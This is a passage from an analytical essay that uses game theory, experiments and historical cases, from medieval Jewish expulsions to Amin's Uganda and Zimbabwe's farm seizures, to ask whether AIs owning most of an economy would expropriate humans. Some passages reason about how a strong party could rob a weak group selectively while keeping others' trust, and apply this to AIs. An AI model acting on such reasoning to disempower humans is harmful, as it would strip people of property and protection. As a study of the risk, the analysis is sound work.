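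| What happens in one year | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler robs A, nobody resists | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Ruler robs A, only A resists | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Ruler robs A, both resist | no gain | −1 | −1 |

If the game lasts one year, B gains 1 by doing nothing and loses 1 by helping, so it does nothing. A foresees this and doesn't resist.

If the game goes on indefinitely, there is an equilibrium in which the ruler robs nobody. Both groups resist any robbery, whoever the victim is. If either group ever fails to resist, cooperation between them ends for good, and the ruler robs both of them every year. When the ruler tries to rob A, B loses 1 this year and nothing afterward if it resists, but if it doesn't, it gains 1 this year and loses 6 in every later year. Resisting is better for B if the discount factor is above 0.25. At 0.95, failing to resist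 would leave B 2 better off this year but lose it a discounted total of 114 in later years.

But the bad outcome is also an equilibrium, however patient everyone is. If A and B each expect the other to do nothing, neither gains by resisting alone, and the ruler robs A forever. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so which outcome occurs depends only on what the groups expect of each other. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people can punish wrongdoers together only if they share a standard for what counts as a wrong. An institution that announces such a standard, and keeps it clear and stable, can move a society from the bad outcome to the good one.

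A matters to B in this game because B can't stop a robbery without A's help. Weak owners can't offer that help. Suppose A can no longer affect the outcome, and two stronger groups, B and C, can stop any robbery by resisting together. They could keep a broad rule, under which their cooperation ends if they let the ruler rob A, and the same calculation would make this rule stable. They could also keep a narrow rule that protects only B and C, and share in what the ruler takes from A every year. The narrow rule is also stable, and B and C are richer under it.

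The broad rule also depends on a threat that B and C would rather not carry out. Once the ruler has robbed A, both would gain by keeping their alliance and agreeing that A was a special case. That is easy to agree on if, as Grace feared, everyone recognizes the boundary around A.

Models of rulers and their inner circles suggest the same limit. Li (2022), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, describes a king's council whose members can fight him for the throne. If the king can rob even one member, none of them is safe and the throne is worth fighting for, so war is a permanent danger. In the simplest version of the model, the danger goes away only if each member can veto his own persecution. Li's model contains nobody outside the council, but robbing a peasant would presumably not alarm a councillor who still had his veto. The economist Roger Myerson similarly explains that a leader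 might accept constitutional limits because supporters won't fight for someone who can ignore them after he has won. His promises have to be believable to those supporters more than to anyone else. *The Political Economy of Liberal Democracy* reaches a related result about democratic settlements. When an elite that cares about property bargains with a majority that cares about political rights, the outcome is generally not a liberal democracy, which needs low inequality and weak identity divisions.

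### Bribes in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had 378 people play Weingast's game repeatedly for money, in groups of one leader and two responders, and compared them with 144 earlier players whose partners changed every round. With changing partners, leaders robbed someone 92.5% of the time in the later rounds, nearly always by robbing one responder and bribing the other. Keeping the same three people together for fifty rounds lowered this to 67.4%. Letting the responders also exchange private messages lowered it below 45%.

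Joint resistance depended most on what the bribed responder said. When both responders said they would resist, both did so in 48% to 70% of cases. When the bribed responder hadn't said so, both resisted in at most 4% of cases. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, found the same rates of robbery and resistance when a group made each decision.

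Some people did refuse the bribe and resist at their own expense, which is good for outsiders, but leaders retaliated. In nine of the eight-round games in which robbery persisted, only the bribed responder had resisted in the first round, and in eight of those nine the leader switched to robbing that person. In another version, where the experimenters shuffled the responders' labels every round so that leaders couldn't tell who had resisted, bribed responders resisted 30.2% of the time, up from 12.8%.

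Assadi expects AIs to defend humans out of fear that they will be next. In this experiment, the same fear kept people quiet, because the leader could choose whom to target next based on who had helped. A strong party that can watch its weaker allies could do the same. Niemöller's warning about staying quiet while others are taken applies only where staying quiet is no safer than speaking up.

### Foreign merchants in other people's ports

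Historians disagree about the best-known example of reputation working within a group. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, studied the Maghribis, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean who relied on agents in distant ports. These agents could easily keep the money from a sale. Greif argues that the traders formed a coalition that shared news, and that no member would hire an agent who had cheated another member. In his account, if a known cheat later hired a coalition member as his agent, the member could cheat him without losing his own good name.

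Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject Greif's account of a coalition among the Maghribi traders. They argue that none of his examples shows such a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents, though some also formed a web of trusted associates. Greif defended his reading in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. Even if he is right, the case shows only how reputation can protect members of a coalition. The dispute is about agents who cheated the merchants who hired them, so it reveals little about what happened to anyone who cheated an outsider.

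The history of merchant guilds is more useful here, because the rulers who robbed foreign merchants went on trading with other foreigners. Greif explained this with Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast in a 1994 paper, and later developed the explanation in the chapter that describes the Boston riot. Repeat business protects a merchant only while his continued trade is worth at least as much to the town as the goods it could seize. Suppose the town could seize goods worth 60 from any merchant. At a discount factor of 0.95, it will spare a merchant if losing him would cost it at least 3 a year. With fifty merchants in port, losing one might cost the town 4 a year, so they are all safe, but with a hundred, losing one might cost only 1 a year, so the town robs one of them.

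Each robbery then leaves fewer merchants, which makes each remaining one more valuable to the town and therefore safer. A merchant who understands this has no reason to leave when he sees the town rob a colleague. A boycott by everyone would deter the town, but any merchant who broke it could get excellent terms, and the town would have good reason to honor them while the others stayed away. Robbing outsiders selectively can therefore make a ruler's promises to everyone else more believable, which is worse for the weak than an L of zero.

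Bruges, in Flanders, kept abusing the privileges it had granted to foreign merchants, and in 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreigners moved their trade to Aardenburg. After two years of negotiation they came back under a new agreement. Bruges then honored the rights of the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but ignored its promises to the Germans. The German merchants' office in Bruges could represent only those who were in town, so the city didn't expect it to keep all German traders away in a future dispute.

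The Italians and Spaniards who had left Bruges alongside the Germans in 1280 got what they wanted, and when the Germans organized another embargo in 1307, only Germans took part. By then German towns had learned to discipline one another. During an embargo of Norway in 1284, they had expelled Bremen's merchants from all their offices abroad because Bremen refused to join. The 1307 embargo lasted two years, and afterward Bruges kept its agreements with the Germans. Flemish trade grew for the next fifty years. When a dispute led to another embargo in 1358, Bruges tried to split the Germans by offering privileges to Cologne. Cologne refused, and in 1360 Bruges agreed to written terms detailed enough to rule out one-sided readings.

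von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, doubt that guilds had to punish their own members to make embargoes work. In their version it was enough that guilds could restrict who joined. Either way, the Germans became safe when they could hurt Bruges together. For a quarter of a century, their treatment had not cost the city its good name with the Italians.

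### Making a whole town answer

European towns also gave insiders a reason to care when one of their own cheated an outsider. Greif, in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, calls this the community responsibility system. Suppose fifty Florentines each make 10 a year in London, and one of them refuses to repay 100 to a Londoner. London can't reach him in Florence, but until someone pays, it can seize the goods of any Florentine in London or bar all Florentines. Barring them would lose Florence 500 a year, more than the 100 he owes, so Florence's own court makes him pay, even though no judge has authority over both towns. According to Greif's *History Lessons* (2006), the system let merchants deal with people whose past they didn't know and whom they never expected to meet again.

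In the late thirteenth century, towns began to move toward holding only the individual debtor liable. Greif thinks the community responsibility system contributed to this change by encouraging trade that it could then no longer govern well.

James Fearon and David Laitin, in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), found a similar arrangement between ethnic groups. Each group can keep the peace by ignoring a wrong done by a member of the other and trusting that group to punish its own culprit. Or each can retaliate against the whole of the other group, so that fear of a spiral of violence restrains everyone. Under the first arrangement, a Florentine who cheated in London would lose standing at home, even though his victim was an outsider. But his neighbors would be punishing him to protect their own business in London. Once London had nothing they wanted and held none of their goods,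 they would have no reason to punish him.

### How people treat outsiders in experiments

*Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014), by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu, pooled many experiments on how group membership affects cooperation. People cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by 0.32 of a standard deviation. At that size, a random person dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, against 50% if group membership made no difference. The gap was 0.19 when one person divided money and the other could do nothing, and 0.42 when each person's earnings depended on both. It was also larger when both sides knew they shared a group. This is what one would expect if people were kind to insiders partly because they hoped for kindness back. Most of the gap came from extra generosity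 toward insiders rather than hostility toward outsiders.

In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), Angelo Romano and colleagues had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners, by a similar margin across the nations, and did so whether their choices were private or public. If people expected their peers to think worse of them for shortchanging foreigners, the gap should have shrunk when choices were public.

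These experiments study the person who cheats, but L depends on the bystanders. *Parochial altruism in humans* (2006), by Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr, comes closer. In this study in Papua New Guinea, one person divided money with another, and a third could pay to punish an unfair division. The three came from the same tribe or from different ones. Punishers protected victims from their own tribe much more than victims from another, whichever tribe the unfair person belonged to. People who divided unfairly also expected leniency from punishers of their own tribe.

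The differences are moderate, and the stakes were small. Strangers in a laboratory also have no trade to lose and no law to rely on, so we can infer little from the results about a merchant with a business to protect. The results suggest that people consider cheating an outsider less serious than cheating an insider, but still wrong, and that cheaters know this.

### When insiders take fright

Robbing one group does sometimes scare off another. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa forbade its merchants to go there. Four years later the ruler sent ambassadors to promise compensation and better treatment. The Genoese returned in large numbers, and robbers killed many of them and took goods worth 200,000 lire. When a later ruler invited both the Genoese and the Venetians, neither felt safe enough to come, although Venice was Genoa's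 great rival and both were eager for the trade.

In Bruges, the city's abuses followed a pattern that spared the Italians, so they could see why they were safe and the Germans were not. The Venetians could not tell why they would fare better than the Genoese in Tabriz. The ruler there had broken a promise he had just gone out of his way to make, and his successor could offer no guarantee that anyone believed.

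As Grace would have predicted, insiders became alarmed only where the limits of the cheating were unclear. A careful stronger party would make those limits clear by naming the victims in advance, acting through the usual courts, giving the weaker insiders a share, and continuing to treat everyone else well. For owners who can't retaliate, a statute that expropriates only them may be more dangerous than open plunder, because open plunder frightens everyone who sees it.

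## When rulers turn on wealthy minorities without power

The kings of medieval England treated the kingdom's Jews as a separate class in law and took property from them by statute while leaving everyone else alone. For about a century the kings protected this community because taxing it was profitable, then ruined it through assessments, a statute and finally letters to the sheriffs. Mark Koyama's *The political economy of expulsion* (2010) puts the community at perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 people in a country of about four million. They had no soldiers and no seats in Parliament. As a group they were very rich, though a few families held most of the money. Margolis argues in *Evidence that the Majority of Medieval English Jews were not Moneylenders* that the great majority could not have lived by finance.

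### Protection that paid

The Church condemned lending at interest, but in practice it punished only Christians for it. Other trades were closing to Jews in the twelfth century, so many moved into lending, where they had few competitors. They could legally charge up to two pence in the pound per week, or 43⅓% a year. The richest of these lenders, Aaron of Lincoln, left about £100,000 when he died in 1186.

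In March 1190 local barons led a massacre of the Jews of York, apparently to burn the records of their own debts. Contemporaries wrote that King Richard I was furious, partly because his treasury bore the loss. In 1194 his government ordered lenders to record every loan in writing and keep the record in a locked chest, with two Christians and two Jews holding the keys. A royal office called the Exchequer of the Jewry ran the system, judged disputes and made debtors pay.

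The chests protected lenders against a repeat of the attack at York, but they also let the king see exactly what the lenders owned. The law gave him a claim to all of it. A legal treatise of about 1230, which the Magna Carta Project quotes, held that "The Jew can have nothing that is his own", because whatever he acquired he acquired for the king. Koyama calls the Exchequer an imperfect commitment device. It gave the king a reason to keep the lenders solvent, which is the c of the expropriation condition, but nobody could punish him if he broke his promises to them. He had to keep his promises to barons because they had knights of their own.

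### The levies of the 1240s

The king's main tool was the tallage, a tax that a lord could impose on his dependents whenever he liked. In the 1230s a tallage on the Jews was usually about £3,000, payable over several years. Then Henry III went to war in France, and Parliament refused him new taxes. In 1241 his officials counted every Jew over the age of twelve, sealed the chests, listed the contents and demanded £13,333. They assessed one man, Aaron of York, at £3,591, at a time when a farm laborer would have needed about two months to earn a pound. Using a nearly complete set of returns, Robert Stacey showed in *Royal Taxation and the Social Structure of Medieval Anglo-Jewry* (1985) that the community paid this levy in full and on time. Ten people paid more than three-quarters of it. In 1244 Henry demanded another £40,000.

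Stacey's *Parliamentary Negotiation and the Expulsion of the Jews from England* (1997) estimates the Jewish community's wealth in 1240 at 200,000 marks (about £133,000), equal to a third of all the coin in England. Half was debts owed by borrowers, and half was gold, jewels and other goods. Until then the crown had taken about 3,000 marks a year. Between 1241 and 1258 it took about 6,000 a year, or about half of that wealth in total.

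These figures make the earlier restraint look fragile. Koyama reports that Italian bankers later charged Edward I, Henry's son, between 14% and 140% a year. A king who could borrow at 14% would value 3,000 marks a year, forever, at about 24,000 marks paid at once. The gold and goods alone came to 100,000 marks. This estimate of c is too low, since the king also collected fines, took a third of a lender's estate at death, and could reward a noble by forgiving his debts, but these would have had to be worth three times as much as the taxes to close the gap. So c was probably never large enough to protect the lenders from a king who needed cash. It seems more likely that Henry held back in the 1230s because he was less pressed for money. His father, King John, had demanded £44,000 from the Jews in 1211 to pay for his wars.

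The lenders' only bargaining power would have been the ability to leave the country, and Henry forbade them to go. In 1254 he refused Elias of London permission to leave. When Elias escaped with his own bonds, Henry prosecuted him for carrying off the king's goods.

The levies also turned other people against the lenders. Lenders had to pay in coin, so they called in loans early and sold bonds at a steep discount, often to courtiers and members of the royal family. The buyers collected ruthlessly and took the land that secured the loans. Great lords had friends at court and other sources of credit, but minor knights did not, and many risked losing their estates. During the civil war of the 1260s, rebels killed Jews in London, Worcester and Canterbury and broke open the chests that held the loan records. The rebel leader, Simon de Montfort, canceled the debts that some sixty men owed to Jewish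 lenders. From 1268 the knights in Parliament repeatedly refused to grant taxes unless the king curbed the lending.

By then there was little left to protect. When Edward I demanded 25,000 marks in 1274, many Jews could not pay and he imprisoned them. The next year he banned Jews from lending at interest through the Statute of the Jewry, which Mundill (2009) reprints in *The Statute of the Jewry, 1275*. The statute upheld existing loans but canceled any further interest on them. It also confined Jews to certain royal towns and made every Jew over seven wear a yellow felt badge. They could live by trade or labor, but according to The National Archives' *Jews in England 1290* they could not join guilds or own farmland, which shut them out of most trades. In return, Edward got a tax of six shillings and eight pence on each sack of exported wool. Koyama describes this as trading a shrinking asset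 of uncertain value for a steady income.

Edward treated the Jews more harshly once they were worth so little to him. In November 1278 his officials arrested all the Jews of England on suspicion of clipping silver from coins. By the following May, officials had executed 269 of them in London. Christians faced the same charge, but the authorities treated Jews as the main suspects.

### The bargain of 1290

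When Edward returned in 1289 from Gascony, his territory in southwestern France, he owed £110,000 to the Riccardi, a firm of Italian bankers. Stacey traces the debt to pacifying Gascony, keeping a court abroad and paying a £20,000 ransom for the king's cousin, though the National Archives links the tax Edward then sought to a war with France. In June 1290 Edward had the chests sealed again and set a mid-July deadline for declaring any other loans. This was the ordinary procedure for a tallage, so he was probably not yet planning to expel anyone. But a tallage would have raised only a few thousand pounds.

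Parliament could raise far more money for Edward I than England's Jews could, but its members did not trust him. He had licensed courtiers, including his wife, to go on trading in Jewish bonds after he and his father had promised to stop it. In 1285 he had considered making Jewish lending legal again. As long as there were Jews in England, he could go back on his word whenever he needed money. So the knights in Parliament asked him to expel the Jews, which he could not quietly reverse. On July 18, 1290, he ordered all Jews to leave by November 1, and Parliament granted him a tax on movable goods that brought in about £116,000, the largest grant to any medieval English king.

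Stacey estimates that about 2,000 people left, and the National Archives about 3,000. On the lower figure, the tax came to £58 for each person expelled, more than ten years' pay for a farm laborer. This overstates the price of the expulsion, because Edward had also bought the great lords' support with new land laws. Still, Stacey finds it hard to explain why the knights would pay so much to be rid of a small and impoverished community. They may have been paying mainly for certainty. They were right to worry about Edward's promises, since by 1292 he was evading one of the other concessions he had made in 1290.

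The fall in c alone doesn't explain why Edward expelled the Jews. He kept their houses, gave many of them to supporters, and took over bonds worth £20,000, most of which he never collected. Koyama concludes that the Jews were still worth more to him as taxpayers than everything he got by seizing their property. The reaction of others tipped the balance. Parliament offered to pay for the expulsion, so L, which is normally a cost, was negative. Suppose Edward could have raised £5,000 from the Jews every year forever, which is a generous assumption. At an interest rate of 14%, that income was worth about £41,000, and Parliament was offering nearly three times as much.

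The case also complicates the idea that limits on rulers protect property, because such limits can endanger people who have no say in them. The king's promises to the knights became more believable because he gave up income that he could take from the Jews without the knights' consent. Magna Carta, which rebel barons had forced on King John in 1215, already contained clauses protecting heirs from interest on debts to Jewish lenders. Koyama argues that the rise of Parliament secured the rights of an elite and worsened the position of a group outside it.

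### France in 1306 and 1307

Sixteen years later, Philip IV of France did the same thing more abruptly. At dawn on July 22, 1306, soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in the kingdom on his orders, according to *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama 2019). He expelled the Jews and took what they owned. In October 1307 his officers arrested the Templars, an order of warrior monks whose house in Paris had long served as a royal treasury. The Templars were wealthy, and they had lost their main purpose in 1291, when the crusaders lost their last major stronghold in the Holy Land. Philip charged them with heresy. The pope dissolved the order in 1312 and gave most of its land to another religious order, but Philip's officials had collected the income in the meantime. Philip seems to have found it easy to rob one rich, isolated group after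 robbing another, even though the Templars were Christians and many of them were nobles. His son let the Jews back in 1315 on condition that they lend money and serve the crown's finances. A later king expelled them again in 1394.

### Cold summers

The records of Jewish communities across Europe are good enough to study statistically how often rulers behave this way, which a few cases can't show. In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (2017), Anderson, Johnson and Koyama counted 1,366 persecutions (821 expulsions and 545 violent attacks) in 936 cities between 1100 and 1800. They compared each city's record with April to September temperatures, which other researchers had reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and old documents. Cold summers ruined harvests, so if hunger and empty treasuries set off persecution, it should have followed cold years.

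Colder summers made persecutions of Jews more likely. In an average five-year period, a city with a Jewish community had about a 2% chance of a persecution, but the chance rose to between 3% and 3.5% after five years in which summers were a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual. These estimates compare the same city in different periods and allow for events that affected all of Europe at once. Future temperatures, which could not have caused persecutions, did not predict them. Leaving out Spain's expulsion of all its Jews in 1492 and Portugal's in 1497 halves the effect, bringing the chance to about 2.5%. A stricter test with yearly data could not distinguish the effect from zero. The effect is real but modest, and most of the persecutions in the data had other causes.

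The effect was about twice as strong in regions where governments were newer or weaker. Anderson and colleagues think a strong ruler could put down a mob and borrow money to get through a bad year, while a weak one gave way to the mob or robbed the Jews first. The expropriation condition leaves out the cost of defending an owner's property when other people want to attack her, and the yearly benefit c has to cover that cost too. In 1320, after several terrible harvests, the French king tried to protect the Jews, whom the crown had readmitted five years earlier. But bands of peasants attacked royal castles and then killed Jews across the south, and he could stop them only where his officials were strong.

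Cities under rulers who faced more limits on their power were no safer for Jews, and neither were cities in countries that protected capital better. That fits what happened in England. The link between cold and persecution disappeared after about 1600. In France, persecutions per year of Jewish residence in a city fell to about a tenth of their earlier rate, and in Germany to about a sixth. Anderson and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to stronger states, and also to better grain markets. They find little sign that people hated Jews any less. Stronger states could safely ignore that hatred, though the same power later made the Holocaust possible.

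### Plague and usefulness

The Black Death killed about 40% of Europeans between 1347 and 1352, and many people accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells. *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) studies the 124 western European cities where Jews are known to have lived in 1347 and the plague's death rate is also known. About half of these cities persecuted their Jews, and persecution was less common in the worst-hit cities.

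Jedwab and colleagues explain this by economic need. A city that had lost most of its people could not easily replace its lenders and merchants as well. High mortality protected Jews more where they lent money or served traders, and less in places close to earlier accusations that Jews had murdered Christian children or defiled communion bread. Because persecution might itself have affected the death rate, the researchers also predicted mortality from each city's trade links to Messina, the Sicilian port where the plague entered Europe in October 1347. The plague was deadlier early on, so cities with closer links to Messina tended to have more deaths, for reasons unrelated to how they felt about Jews. The result held under this test. Cities that persecuted their Jews also grew more slowly over the following centuries. A higher c therefore protected people even during a panic, although half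 the cities still attacked a community that was useful to them.

Need also depends on whether anyone else can do the work. Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali tested this in 2019 with data on more than a thousand German cities. After the Reformation, Protestants could lend at interest more freely than Catholics, so Jewish lenders in Protestant areas faced new Christian competitors. Persecutions then became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones, and the shift was larger in cities where Jews were already established as lenders. Bulow and Rogoff made the same point about debt, that a party who breaks with a partner loses only the difference between that partner and the next best one.

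### Traders nobody could copy or rob

Saumitra Jha's 2013 study of towns in South Asia gives a contrasting case. In the medieval ports of the Indian Ocean, Muslim merchants had an advantage in overseas trade, largely because the annual pilgrimage drew Muslims from many countries to Mecca, which held a large market. Hindus could not join the pilgrimage, so they could not build the same trading network. They could not seize it either, because a mob that burned a merchant's warehouse would not gain his contacts in Arabia.

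Jha found that these ports were about five times less prone to riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1850 to 1950 than comparable towns, even though their populations were more mixed. From 1950 to 1995 they were still about half as prone, although Europeans had long since broken the Muslim merchants' hold on overseas trade. Peace outlasted the trading advantage that began it, perhaps because the two groups had built shared ways of doing business and dividing the gains. The comparison with England is limited because Hindus and Muslims in the ports were often neighbors of roughly similar strength, and no king legally owned either group.

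| Group | What they supplied | Could others replace them? | Could the strong seize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in England, 1240 | Loans and taxes | Hardly | Yes, from written records |
| Jews in England, 1290 | Little | Yes, with wool duties and Parliament's taxes | Yes, but little was left |
| Jews in Protestant Germany | Loans | Increasingly | Yes |
| Muslim merchants in Indian ports | Links to foreign markets | No | Goods only |

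The English lenders were nearly as hard to replace in 1240 as the Indian merchants, but this did not save them, because so much of their wealth was in silver and bonds that officials could quickly list. Being useful protects people best when their usefulness goes with them, as a skill or a network does and wealth in a register does not. Humans who lived on shares in an economy run by AIs would be vulnerable in the same way as the English lenders, since everything they owned would be on record and none of it would depend on their help.

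The ruler's need for cash determined when he turned on the minority. The levies of the 1240s followed Henry's wars, and the expulsion followed Edward's debts. Assadi expects AIs to weigh a seizure against a long future, but even a patient party can face an emergency in which the present matters much more. It is hard to say whether an AI would ever face one. In a war between AIs, property that none of them needed to protect would be an obvious source of supplies.

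### Hatred as well as gain

None of this explains why the victims were Jews. In a letter of November 5, 1290, Edward wrote that they had gone on charging interest under the name of "courtesy" and that he had made them leave for the honor of Christ. Some historians take the religious motive seriously. Edward had been gravely ill in 1287 and had expelled the Jews of Gascony the same year, and stories that Jews murdered Christian children had spread in England for more than a century. Other historians point to hostility toward lending itself. In *Banishing Usury*, Dorin (2015) shows that from the mid-thirteenth century rulers across western Europe also banished foreign moneylenders, most of them Christians from northern Italy, and that from 1274 church law required them to do so.

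Koyama's best evidence against a purely religious motive is that Henry III kept Jews, including Elias of London, from leaving. Until 1280, a Jew who became a Christian also forfeited all property to the crown, which discouraged conversion. This is better evidence about Henry's motives than about Edward's or those of their subjects. The people who demanded the expulsion may well have hated Jews, and their hatred affected what Edward could sell them.

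The plague evidence separates the two motives better. High mortality did less to restrain persecution in cities that the plague first reached in January, April or May, around Epiphany and Easter, when Christians were inclined to blame Jews for the death of Jesus. It did more where the plague arrived during Advent or Lent, which were seasons of penance. The economic gain from persecution does not change with the church calendar. Hatred can also last much longer than any economic reason for it. Anderson and colleagues cite Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth's finding that German towns that had massacred Jews during the Black Death saw more violence against Jews in the 1920s.

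Gain seems to better explain when rulers robbed minorities, and hatred which minorities they chose. Rulers had a similar mixture of motives for robbing the Moriscos of Spain, the Jews of Nazi Germany and the Asians of Uganda. An AI might not hate humans, which would remove one of the two motives. But an absence of hatred would not have helped the Jews of England much in 1290, when Edward I expelled them and showed no sign of rage. His letters to the sheriffs forbade anyone to injure the Jews on their way out and ordered safe conduct to London, at the Jews' own expense.

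## What mass expropriation costs the expropriator

Edward I expelled about 2,000 people, probably too few and too poor for their loss to noticeably affect the English economy. Larger seizures better show the two costs in the expropriation condition: lost dealings with the victims (c) and other people's reactions (L). Assadi's main evidence that these costs are ruinous comes from Russia, where the Bolsheviks tried to seize almost everything within three years.

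### Russia under War Communism

As soon as the Bolsheviks came to power in November 1917, they began seizing the estates of the aristocracy and the land and treasures of the Church. They took the banks in January 1918 and large-scale industry in June. They also refused to repay $4.5 billion that earlier governments had borrowed abroad for the war. That summer they began requisitioning grain to feed the towns, and later they set each region a quota to deliver at far below market prices. Historians call this system War Communism.

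Assadi said in his interview with Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, estimated Russia's national income for these years from records of sixty industrial products and nine agricultural ones. Their figures cover the territory that became the Soviet Union, and the table shows them as percentages of 1913 output.

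| | 1917 | 1918 | 1921 | 1927/28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 45 | 111 |
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 16 | 118 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 | 100 |
| National income | 82 | 50 | 38 | 110 |
| National income per person | 77 | 47 | 37 | 97 |

Assadi's figure for industry is about right for large factories, which produced 78% less in 1921 than in 1917, but the output of small workshops fell much less. Total agricultural output fell by 44% over the same four years, close to his figure for grain. The falls are larger when measured from 1913, but the First World War had caused part of them before the Bolsheviks took anything.

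Russia's civil war makes it harder to say how much of the collapse the seizures caused. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) gives several reasons to blame the seizures more than the fighting. Half of the fall in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest battles. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut their sowing by a fifth in provinces that saw fighting and by 12% in provinces that saw none. Rye yields in the central farming region fell by more than 30% where armies fought and by more than 20% where they didn't. On these figures, roughly three-fifths of the damage to farming would have happened without any fighting nearby. The economy also failed to revive when the war died down in 1920. Recovery began only in 1922, the year after the New Economic Policy let peasants sell their surplus again.

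There are some reasons for caution in blaming the disruption on confiscation. The statistics for 1918 are the least reliable of the whole period. Large factories had been making weapons for a war that Russia left in March 1918, so they would have shrunk under any government. Germany had occupied Ukraine, which grew two-fifths of the prewar grain harvest, and a drought struck in 1921. Peasants had also been holding back grain since before the revolution because there was so little to buy with the money. Harrison and Markevich think confiscation was probably the first cause of the disruption, but they say the subject still needs a definitive study.

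The Bolsheviks gained very little from what they took. The banks held less wealth that could be spent at once than they had expected. Peasant communities kept most of the land from the great estates, which won the government some loyalty but no grain. Requisitioning did bring in grain, but peasants planted less because they expected the government to take the harvest. Compared with staying at its 1917 level of output, Russia lost about 2.4 years' worth of 1917 output from 1918 to 1922.

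Ordinary people bore most of this loss. In the spring of 1919 an average worker in Petrograd ate fewer than 1,600 calories a day. Markevich and Harrison estimate that war, hunger and disease caused 13 million excess deaths between 1914 and 1923, only one in eight of them on the battlefields of the First World War. The Bolsheviks stayed in power throughout. They tightened the system in 1920, as output stagnated, and gave it up only when sailors at Kronstadt and peasants in Tambov threatened a new civil war.

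The table's last column is awkward for Assadi. By 1928 agriculture and large-scale industry were both producing more than in 1913, yet the landlords, bankers and factory owners never got their property back. It was enough for recovery that peasants and small traders could keep what they earned. (Income per person was still about a quarter below where the prewar trend would have taken it. Some of that gap may be the lasting price of frightening off investors, but nobody can separate that from the effects of two wars.)

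### Amin's gifts to his soldiers

In August 1972 Idi Amin, who had seized power in Uganda the year before, gave the country's Asians ninety days to leave. Most belonged to families that had come from India under British rule. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) cites a BBC report that Asians made up less than 1% of the population, owned 90% of businesses and paid 90% of taxes. Perhaps 50,000 people left, about half of them for Britain, and Amin's government gave out more than 5,000 of their businesses, farms and estates.

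Amin accused the Asians of milking the economy and said that God had told him in a dream to expel them. He also had practical reasons. The army had put him in power and expected rewards, and the Asians' shops and factories made good ones. The expulsion was also popular, because many Africans resented the Asians' hold on trade, which the previous government had already begun to restrict.

Uganda's total output fell by only about 5% in the three years after Amin expelled the country's Asians and seized their businesses, partly because most Ugandans grew their own food. The businesses did much worse. New owners often sold the stock and could not replace it, because they lacked the suppliers, credit and experience of the people who had built the firms. By 1979 manufacturing had shrunk by about two-thirds, and the sugar industry, which two Asian families had largely created, had nearly stopped.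 The expulsion can't account for all of this decline, because Amin's murders, military spending and war with Tanzania also did great damage.

Amin himself bore little of the cost, so L should measure the loss to whoever makes the decision. Suppose a ruler collects 15% of national income in taxes, and a seizure reduces national income by 10 a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, the country's loss is worth 200, but the ruler's share is worth only 30. If the property is worth 50 to him as gifts for his soldiers, he gains by seizing it. AIs that owned nearly the whole economy would together bear nearly the whole loss, so they would have a stronger reason than Amin had not to seize human property.

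Amin's successors eventually wanted the Asians back. A 1982 law allowed them to reclaim their property, but little happened until the early 1990s, when Yoweri Museveni's government returned thousands of buildings and businesses because it needed investment and foreign loans. Many of the former owners sold them, but the Madhvani and Mehta families rebuilt their sugar estates.

### Zimbabwe's farms

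In 2000 about 4,500 white farmers owned much of Zimbabwe's best land, which colonial governments had taken from Africans. That February voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the state take farms without paying for the land. Veterans of the independence war then began to occupy farms, with the government's encouragement. Within a few years the state had taken nearly all the white-owned farms, about 10 million hectares, and settled some 170,000 black families there. Officials and army officers got many of the larger farms.

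The white farmers lost their homes and businesses, and perhaps 200,000 of their workers lost their jobs. Sales of tobacco, the main export crop, fell from about 237 million kilograms in 2000 to less than 50 million in 2008. The economy shrank by more than 40%, and the currency became worthless. Drought, an expensive war in Congo and the central bank's printing of money all contributed.

Zimbabwe is the clearest case of a seizure that harmed people other than the owners by making property less useful. Farmers had borrowed against their land, and once the state owned it, banks could not recover the loans or safely make new ones. Assadi similarly warns that robbing humans might disrupt capital markets.

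But tobacco sales have recovered, passing their old level in 2018 and reaching a record of more than 350 million kilograms in 2025. Most of the growers are now small farmers who can't mortgage their land, so merchants lend them seed and fertilizer against the crop. Ian Scoones and his colleagues followed resettled families in Masvingo province and found that many were investing in their farms and doing reasonably well (*Zimbabwe's Land Reform*, 2010). The recovery took eighteen years, though, and at a discount factor of 0.95, a yearly loss that lasts eighteen years costs 60% as much as one that lasts forever.

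In 2020 Zimbabwe's government agreed to pay the former owners $3.5 billion for buildings, irrigation and other improvements, but nothing for the land. The first payment, in 2025, was $3.1 million, or 1% of what the state owed on the first 378 farms. The farmers were to receive the rest in government bonds. Zimbabwe wants foreign lenders to reschedule its debts, and they have pressed it to compensate the farmers. The seizure did cost the state, but this cost came about 25 years afterward.

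### Lords without tenants

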